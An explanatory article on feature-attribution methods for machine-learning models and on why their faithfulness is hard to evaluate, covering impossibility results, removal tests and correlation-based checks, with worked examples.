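# Why feature-importance methods are hard to evaluate, and what correlation-based checks can show

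## What feature attribution methods compute

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. These parts, called features, may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. Dozens of methods compute such scores, and they often give different results for the same output. Choosing between them is hard because nobody knows the correct scores for a real model. Researchers therefore rely on indirect checks, many of which compute a correlation between two sets of scores. What such a correlation can show depends partly on what the methods compute.

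### One number per feature

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, treats a model as a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns one number, $f(x)$. A classifier that chooses among a thousand kinds of object returns a thousand numbers, so the user first picks one class and treats its score as $f$. This score is usually the logit, the raw score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. An attribution is a list of $d$ numbers, one per feature, for one output at one input. For an image, the list has the same shape as the image, and people display it as a heatmap, called an attribution map or saliency map.

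In most methods, a positive number means the feature raised the score and a negative number means it lowered the score, though some methods discard the sign. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust Explainability* that the literature uses attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms, even though the words refer to different quantities.

### Methods built on the gradient

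The oldest of the common methods for neural networks is the plain gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the size of the weight on a pixel shows how important that pixel is. A deep network is not linear, but very close to one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score:

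$$\text{Gradient}_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is the rate at which the score changes when feature $i$ changes by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues then took absolute values, so their maps contain no negative scores. For colour images, they kept only the largest of the three channel values at each pixel.

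The gradient can be zero for a feature that mattered, a problem called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. ReLU, the rectified linear unit used in most image networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, even though $x$ is the only feature.

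Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature:

$$\text{GradientInput}_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The motive again comes from the linear case, where weight times value is exactly what a feature adds to the total. For other models, *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. This product doesn't fix the saturation problem in the example above, because an input of two times a gradient of zero is still zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) also points out that a pixel with value 0 always scores 0. If 0 encodes black, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network correctly recognises the ball.

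Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by bringing in a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the features being absent. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies by the distance travelled in each feature:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

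In the saturating example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole rise in the output. In general, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total to within 5% of this difference.

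They argue for using a baseline because people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. They recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image or, for text, an all-zero embedding (an embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent a word). People also use the average input, examples drawn from the training data, or a blurred copy of the image. With a black baseline, the black ball again gets zero attribution, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero on all its pixels.

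SmoothGrad addresses a different complaint, which is that gradient maps look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues followed the derivatives for a single pixel while changing an image by amounts too small for a person to see, and found that they swung sharply. A local average, they argued, should mean more than the value at one point. So SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input $n$ times and averages the resulting maps:

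$$\text{SmoothGrad}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \text{Gradient}_i(x + g_k), \qquad g_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

They found that noise of 10–20% of the image's range worked well and that using more than about 50 copies made little difference. They judged both settings by eye because there was no accepted way to measure a map's quality.

### Methods that alter the backward pass

Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes a gradient by carrying a signal from the output back through the layers. Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes what happens at each ReLU. If $h$ is the value that went into the unit on the forward pass and $r$ is the signal coming back from above, the unit passes down

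$$r_{\text{below}} = \mathbf{1}[h > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[r > 0] \cdot r$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ordinary backpropagation has only the condition on $h$. The extra condition discards signals from neurons that would lower the activation under study, and the pictures come out much cleaner. The price, which Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge, is that the result is no longer a true gradient of anything.

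Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, reasoned that the last convolutional layer of an image network offers the best compromise between high-level content, such as object parts, and information about where things are. That layer consists of feature maps $M^k$, each a small grid showing where the network detected one learned pattern. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight, the average gradient of the class score over its $Z$ cells, and then adds the maps up:

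$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial M^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{GradCAM} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k M^k\Big)$$

The final ReLU keeps only regions that count in favour of the class. In VGG-16, a standard image classifier of the period, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, so the map shows blurry patches when enlarged to the size of the photograph. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

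Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, does without gradients. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin with the output score itself and share it out backwards, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. A neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes to each of its inputs $i$ a share in proportion to what that input contributed:

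$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}} \, R_k$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight on its connection to $k$. Each neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives, and the relevances of the pixels are the attribution. The denominator can come close to zero, so a common variant, LRP-ε, adds a small constant to it.

Keeping the total constant only loosely constrains the pixel scores. Bach and colleagues show that a rule giving every input a score with the same sign as the prediction would also keep the total constant, and they define LRP as a set of constraints that many different rules can meet. The score also doesn't have to end up on the pixels. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the basic rule, run on VGG-16, left 92% of the predicted class's score on the bias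 terms, the constants the network adds at its neurons. The positive and negative scores on the pixels largely cancelled. DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP also from Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each neuron's activation with its activation under a reference input. On certain networks, several of these methods give identical results.

### LIME, SHAP and attention

Other methods need no access to the inside of the network. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which runs the model on many inputs close to $x$, fits a linear model to the predictions and uses its coefficients as scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory to divide the difference between this prediction and the average prediction among the features. Each feature's share is its average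 effect over all the orders in which features could be added. For text, some people use a model's attention weights, which set how much each word draws on the others, as word scores, although information also reaches the output by other routes.

### The same model, three different answers

Feature attributions can depend heavily on the choice of method, even for a model small enough to check by hand. One example is $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, which outputs 8 at the input $x = (1, 5)$.

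| Calculation | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | Change in output per unit of change in the feature |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 5 | Amount the feature adds to the output of 8 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 5 | Share of the rise from 0 to 8 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 5) | 3 | 0 | Share of the rise from 5 to 8 |

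The gradient ranks $x_1$ as most important, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline both rank $x_2$ first. If the baseline is (0, 5) instead, Integrated Gradients assigns $x_2$ zero, because $x_2$ has the same value in the input and the baseline and so cannot account for any difference in output between them. All the values in the table are correct. The methods compute different quantities, and the question "which feature mattered most?" is too vague to specify one of them.

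*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) includes a factor of one half for Integrated Gradients on a linear model, which would halve the zero-baseline scores to (1.5, 2.5). This factor is a mistake, because the gradient of a linear function is the same all along the path, so its average is the weight itself. The halved scores would also add up to 4, while completeness requires 8.

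The gradient also depends on the units of each feature. If $x_2$ is recorded in tens, its value becomes 0.5 and its weight becomes 10. The model's behaviour has not changed, but the gradient is now (3, 10), which ranks $x_2$ first, while gradient times input is still (3, 5).

Attribution methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because the smaller value determines the output, while Shapley averaging gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who work through this example, call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, so a heatmap means little unless its author also reports the choices behind it.

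### What people use attributions for

Feature attribution can help debug a model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a biological target, and noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical scores despite having different neighbours. This led them to discover that the network's architecture did not properly combine information about atoms and pairs of atoms.

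Attribution methods are also used to find out whether a model relies on spurious features, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with it. In a classifier that sorted questions by the type of answer they called for, the same team found that the word "charles" had become a trigger for "yes or no". *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a model that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 92.4% accuracy on test data. LIME's word scores showed that the model relied on a quirk of the dataset that would not carry over to real documents.

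Selvaraju and colleagues used such a finding to fix a model. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine, but its accuracy on a separate test set was only 82%. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy rose to 90%. This improvement gives some evidence, which plausible maps alone would not, that the maps had identified a real problem.

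People also want attributions to serve as reasons for decisions. An eye specialist might use a map to see which lesions led a network to its grade for a retinal scan. Nielsen and colleagues cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as giving people a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions about them. A bank that refuses someone credit could report the features with the most negative attribution scores as its reasons, but those scores depend on the baseline. A modest income gets a negative score if the baseline is the average successful applicant, and a positive score if the baseline is an applicant with no income.

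### Correlation and rank correlation

To compare two attribution maps, researchers usually compute a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 1 when the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, fall on a rising straight line, −1 when they fall on a descending one, and around 0 when they have no linear relation. Spearman's rank correlation first replaces each score with its rank, so only the order counts. The scores 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 30 have a Pearson correlation of about 0.88 but a rank correlation of exactly 1. In the worked example, the gradient gives the two features scores of (3, 1), and gradient times input gives them (3, 5). The two methods rank the features in opposite orders, so their rank correlation is −1, although both are correct.

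Real maps have thousands of pixels, and the values usually fall in between. In an early use of the idea, Selvaraju and colleagues compared attribution maps with occlusion maps, made by covering patches of an image and recording how the score changed. Over 2,510 images, the average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Both figures are low, but the team took the difference as evidence that Grad-CAM was more faithful, meaning it better reflected what the model does with its input.

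## Faithfulness, and why there is no answer key

Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model does with its input. Plausibility is how reasonable the attribution looks to a person, whatever the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that researchers who explain language models often confused the two, and that most papers did not specify which one they measured.

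*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a medical example. A network learns to detect cancer from X-rays that come from a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre. The cancer centre stamps the time in the top-left corner of its images. Many more of its patients have cancer, so the stamp predicts the diagnosis, and the network may learn to rely on it. If the network relies on nothing else, a faithful map highlights the corner and leaves the patient's body blank, which looks like a malfunction. A map that highlights a suspicious patch of tissue misrepresents what the network uses, but a radiologist would probably choose it over the faithful map because it looks convincing.

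So agreement with experts is evidence only that an explanation is plausible. Zhou and colleagues apply this point to SmoothGrad, because nobody had shown that a correct map should be smooth.

Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't solve the problem either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the predictions that came with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

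### The correct scores are unknown

The most direct test of an attribution would compare it with the correct scores, but nobody has these for a network trained on real data. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) describes this as a contradiction, because if someone could extract the true importance of every feature from a black-box model, it would not be a black box and nobody would need an attribution method. Jacovi and Goldberg use the same reasoning to exclude human judges from tests of faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one.

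Narrower questions can be answered. Someone who already suspects that the network relies on the time stamp can compare its predictions on X-rays with and without the stamp. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, people can't anticipate every such artefact in a dataset, and they use attribution methods to find the ones they haven't thought of. Researchers can also build a task or a model so that they know the answer in advance. This gives them a ground truth for the model they built, but they need a further argument to extend the result to the model that someone wants to explain.

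### A strange map may come from the method or the model

When an attribution map looks odd, the method may have failed, or the map may accurately describe an odd model. Sundararajan and colleagues faced this problem when Integrated Gradients highlighted pixels on a leaf as well as on the cabbage butterfly in a photograph. A common test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, so it would count the leaf pixels as errors. But the network may use the leaf, because the setting of a photograph can help identify the object in it.

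Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem and gives an example from removal tests, which delete features and measure the change in the output. LIME assigns high importance to the body of a bird in a photograph. The tester blanks out the body, and the network still recognises the bird. The tester concludes that LIME was wrong, but the fault may lie with the network's prediction for the altered picture. Even if an attribution should describe the model, mistakes included, the altered picture may look like nothing in the training data, in which case the network's response to it may be poor evidence of how the network handled the original. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of could separate a bad method from a badly behaved model or from side effects of altering the input.

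Another approach is to judge methods by axioms, which are properties that any acceptable method should have. Sensitivity requires that if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. Implementation invariance requires that two networks get identical attributions if they give the same output for every input. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, accept that such axioms are useful sanity checks but object that they do not define a correct explanation.

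The axioms are also open to dispute. Layer-wise relevance propagation violates implementation invariance, because its scores depend on how a network computes its output. This is a defect if an attribution should describe only the relation between inputs and outputs, but not if it should describe the internal computation, because then two networks that compute the same outputs differently should get different scores.

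### "Importance" has no single definition

Even complete knowledge of a model would not always settle which features matter. Haufe and colleagues give an example with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a target $y$ that is independent of $x_2$. In the data, $x_1 = y - x_2$, so the model $f = x_1 + x_2$ recovers $y$ exactly. In a realistic version, a disease affects blood pressure but is unrelated to age. Blood pressure also depends on age, so a model that predicts the disease well uses age to correct the reading.

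Suppose $y = 1$ and $x_2 = 5$, which makes $x_1 = -4$. Setting $x_2$ to zero in the model's input changes the output from 1 to −4, so $x_2$ seems very important. But if $x_2$ had been zero in the world, $x_1$ would have been 1 and the output would still have been 1. On its own, $x_2$ also carries no information about the target. Haufe and colleagues conclude that it is unclear what people mean when they say a model "uses" a feature. They also complain that many methods define importance only by their own algorithm. The paper that introduced LIME, for example, never specified which features a correct explanation should highlight.

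Tests of faithfulness have the same problem. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three widely used measures. In the formulas below, $s(x)$ is the model's score for the class it predicted, and $\phi$ is the list of attributions. $R$ is a set of features selected as important, often those with the highest attributions. The input $x^{R}$ keeps only the features in $R$, and $x^{\setminus R}$ deletes them.

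$$\text{Infidelity}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

$$\text{Sufficiency}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

$$\text{Comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Infidelity is the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict how far the score will fall after a random change $I$ is subtracted from the input. Lower is better. Sufficiency measures how much the score falls when only the selected features remain, and comprehensiveness measures how much it falls when those features are removed. Lower is better for sufficiency, and higher is better for comprehensiveness.

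Two small functions show how a feature set can score well on sufficiency and poorly on comprehensiveness, or the reverse. OR outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and AND outputs 1 only if both are. The input is $(1, 1)$, the selected set is $\{x_1\}$, and deleting a feature sets it to 0.

| Function | Original output | Output with only $x_1$ kept | Output with $x_1$ deleted | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
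|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (perfect) | 0 (worst) |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (worst) | 1 (perfect) |

For OR, $x_1$ is sufficient to produce the output but not necessary, while for AND it is necessary but not sufficient. Whether $\{x_1\}$ is a faithful explanation therefore depends on whether "important" means sufficient or necessary. Zhou and colleagues note that a test that deletes features one at a time would score whichever OR input it deleted first as useless.

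Shanklin and colleagues prove that such disagreements can reverse a ranking. They call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the measures rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four on-off features that outputs 20 when all four are on. Deleting each feature alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. The table compares three attributions. For each, the selected set is the two highest-scoring features, and infidelity is computed by deleting one feature at a time.

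| Attribution | Selected features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each of the three attributions comes first on one measure. This happens even though the model is an ordinary one, in which switching on a feature never lowers the output. A developer could therefore present any of the three as the most faithful by choosing the measure.

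### What the measures have in common

Shanklin and colleagues break a measure of faithfulness into three components. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model. The assessment is the rule for deciding how strongly the model's response to each altered input supports the explanation. The aggregation combines the results into one number.

For infidelity, the comparisons are random changes to the input, the assessment is the squared forecasting error, and the aggregation is an average. Comprehensiveness needs only one comparison, the input without the selected features. Faithfulness correlation deletes random sets of features of a fixed size and computes the Pearson correlation, across sets, between the fall in the model's score and the sum of the deleted features' attributions. The team rewrote eight published measures in this form. The scheme covers only tests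 that keep the model fixed, so it leaves out those that retrain the model or randomize its weights.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these measures disagree because each one defines a different quantity, not because of measurement error. They trace the disagreement to a gap in the concept of faithfulness. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and nobody can judge an explanation's accuracy without knowing what the explanation is supposed to mean. A set of highlighted words could mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words would be enough to produce it. A list of attributions could be a forecast of how the output will change, or just a ranking.

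This argument builds on *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". In an earlier paper that year, Jacovi and Goldberg had found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness, but they identified three assumptions behind existing tests. The first is that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way. The second is that a model reasons similarly whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. The third is that different parts of the input contribute independently, which is false for the logical functions OR and AND.

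Their main example of the gap was a type of text classifier with two parts. A selector picks some of the words, and a predictor predicts the label from those words alone. Researchers had regarded the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor has no other input. But the selector could determine the label itself and encode it in its choice of words, for instance by picking words near the start of the text for one label and near the end for another.

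To see whether this was possible in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict the model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. For one model, the classifier was right on 69% of film reviews and 41% of news articles, compared with 50% and 25% for guessing. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor used the positions, but the usual definition of faithfulness doesn't rule it out. They proposed also requiring that what people infer from an explanation match what the model did. They also argued that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness, because any explanation simplifies the model and a determined critic will always find a counterexample.

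### A test case from consumer credit

To fill the gap, Shanklin and colleagues look to the setting in which people use an explanation. Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must accurately state the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing these reasons. It groups related features into factors and compares the applicant's risk score with that of an approved reference applicant. It then divides the difference among the factors by Shapley averaging and reports the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that a variant of faithfulness correlation would rank possible notices in the same order as this method.

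The setting favours a reference applicant close to the passing score. One purpose of the notice is to show applicants where they fell short, and the official guidance gives comparison with people at or just above the passing score as an example. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a considerably stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every predictor.

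How to treat factors that act together is less clear. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. Shapley averaging splits the 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

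This is the AND function again. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve the problem here but fail for OR. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues find nothing in the law that settles how to rank the factors. The setting can therefore justify some of the choices in a measure of faithfulness, but not others.

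### The impossibility theorem

At the input $(1, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, Shapley averaging also gives each feature a score of one half under both OR and AND. Someone who sees only these scores can't tell whether deleting $x_1$ would change the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that this kind of ambiguity is widespread.

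Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness again means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output (for SHAP, the average prediction). Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

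The theorem also requires a rich class of possible models. For any behaviour the user wants to test, the class must contain models that behave that way near the input and follow simple piecewise-linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this. The feature must also vary continuously, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

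The user wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, for example that raising a feature would increase the output or that it would decrease it. The only evidence is the attribution. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all the models that fit the hypothesis. Under the conditions above, every decision rule satisfies

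$$\text{Specificity} \le 1 - \text{Sensitivity}$$

A coin toss that ignores the attribution already achieves equality, so no rule can guarantee to do better than guessing.

For example, if a model $f$ has a single feature $z$, with input $z = 1$ and baseline $z = 0$, completeness requires the attribution to be $f(1) - f(0)$.

| Model | $f(0)$ | $f(1)$ | Attribution | Effect of raising $z$ slightly above 1 |
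|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| $3z$ up to $z = 0.5$, then $2 - z$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| $2z$ up to $z = 0.5$, then constant at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |

The attribution depends on the model's output at the baseline, but the user's question concerns only the model's behaviour near the input. One can therefore combine any local behaviour with any attribution by changing the model far from the input. The argument also applies to inputs with many features, because linearity covers models that respond to only one of them.

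A positive score therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature will increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the feature. In the X-ray example, a score of zero for the time stamp would not show that the network ignores it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured benefit of the treatment.

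The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice. To measure this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment, while the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks. Every method was close to guessing on images. This is weaker evidence against saliency maps, because the test changed one pixel at a time and people who use these maps usually care about whole regions.

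The theorem leaves several options open. If the model is linear, the attributions are enough to work out how it behaves. The plain gradient, which is not complete, reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the changes are small enough. For larger changes, the user can define the question precisely and run the model many times. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the models whose output moves by over 1% when the pixel values change by 5%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

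*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem beyond complete and linear methods. It defines an explanation as informative if, for someone who already knows the prediction, it narrows down the possible predictions on a random sample of other inputs. If the model could be any differentiable function, the gradient is not informative, because functions with the same gradient at one point can differ arbitrarily elsewhere. SHAP is not informative if the model could be a decision tree of any size. Both become informative when the user knows that the model is simple enough, for instance that its gradients and curvature are small or that the tree is shallow. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest giving users information about the model's stability along with the explanation.

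Correlated features cause problems even when the function being explained is simple. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can't represent even some very simple functions when the features include one correlated group, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when features are collinear, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful and stable.

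## Testing scores by removing features or intervening in the network

Removal tests check an attribution map by changing a model's input features, usually by deleting or replacing the ones the map ranks highest, and measuring how the output changes. They require only the ability to run the model. Researchers with access to a network's internal activations can change those in the same way. These tests are the most direct substitute for ground truth because they measure the model's own behaviour.

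### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the best-known removal tests for images. To draw a deletion curve, the tester sorts the pixels from highest to lowest attribution and replaces them a few at a time. After each step, the tester runs the model again and plots the probability of the original class against the fraction of pixels removed. If the top-ranked pixels are the ones that matter to the model, the probability falls sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is good. To draw an insertion curve, the tester starts with an image whose detail has been removed and restores the pixels in the same order. In this test, a large area is good.

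Both tests need a replacement for missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because an oval patch of pixels restored on a plain canvas might look like a balloon to the classifier.

The replacement value in a removal test plays the same role as the baseline in an attribution method, and it can determine which method scores best. In the earlier example, $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 5)$, the gradient ranks $x_1$ first, while gradient times input ranks $x_2$ first.

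| Replacement values | Feature deleted first | Output after 0, 1 and 2 deletions | Area under the curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $x_1$ | 8, 5, 0 | 4.5 |
| (0, 0) | $x_2$ | 8, 3, 0 | **3.5** |
| (0, 5) | $x_1$ | 8, 5, 5 | **5.75** |
| (0, 5) | $x_2$ | 8, 8, 5 | 7.25 |

Gradient times input scores best when removed features are replaced with zeros, but the plain gradient scores best when the replacement values are (0, 5). A deletion test therefore tends to favour methods that define an absent feature the same way the test does.

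Scores also depend on how spread out the map is. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps did better on deletion, while more spread-out maps did better on insertion because they restore useful secondary details along with the main object. The paper argues for using deletion because it starts at the real image and stays close to it for the first few steps, whereas insertion starts at an arbitrary image far from the real one.

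An older version, region perturbation, replaces small patches of the image instead of single pixels. The usual score is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} \big[ f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \big] \Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. When the tester removes the most relevant patches first, a high AOPC is good. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) added the reverse order, least relevant first, in which the score should hold steady as long as possible, and proposed measuring the area between the two curves. It also acknowledged that this area depends on the quality of the classifier, the replacement procedure and the map, so a poor result doesn't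 show which of the three is at fault.

### Correlating attributions with measured effects

Deletion curves use only the order in which the scores rank the features. Other tests also use the sizes of the scores, to check whether they predict how far the output will fall when features are removed. The simplest test removes one feature at a time and computes the correlation between the scores and the drops in output.

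In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) extended this to sets of features. They noticed that which of two methods looked better could depend on how many pixels were removed. On one image of a handwritten zero, they compared Integrated Gradients with occlusion, which scores each pixel by the effect of deleting it alone. Deleting occlusion's top pixels had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 deletions, Integrated Gradients' top pixels had the larger effect. They concluded that occlusion is better at describing features in isolation and Integrated Gradients at describing many features acting together.

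They turned this into a property called Sensitivity-n. An attribution $\phi$ satisfies it if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features,

$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{S \to 0})$$

where $x_{S \to 0}$ is the input with the features in $S$ set to zero. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction. When $n$ is the total number of features, the property is the same as completeness.

Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they studied satisfies Sensitivity-n for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly. For example, with the AND function at the input $(1, 1)$, deleting either feature lowers the output by 1, so Sensitivity-1 requires scores of 1 and 1. Deleting both features also lowers the output by 1, so Sensitivity-2 requires the two scores to add up to 1, which is impossible if each score is 1.

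To measure how close each method came, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features for each input and each value of $n$, deleted each set, and computed the Pearson correlation between the summed attributions and the drops in output. They averaged the results over a thousand inputs per dataset. Occlusion's correlation started at 1 and declined steadily as the sets grew. On a very shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods gave equivalent results, and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every $n$ because each word contributed almost independently of the others.

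Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined the faithfulness correlation mentioned earlier in nearly the same way:

$$\mu_F = \underset{S:\,|S| = n}{\text{corr}} \Big( \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{S \to x'}) \Big)$$

The tester picks one set size $n$ and any baseline $x'$. Bhatt and colleagues warn that a random sample of sets may give a poor estimate. An input with 100 features has about 17 trillion different sets of ten.

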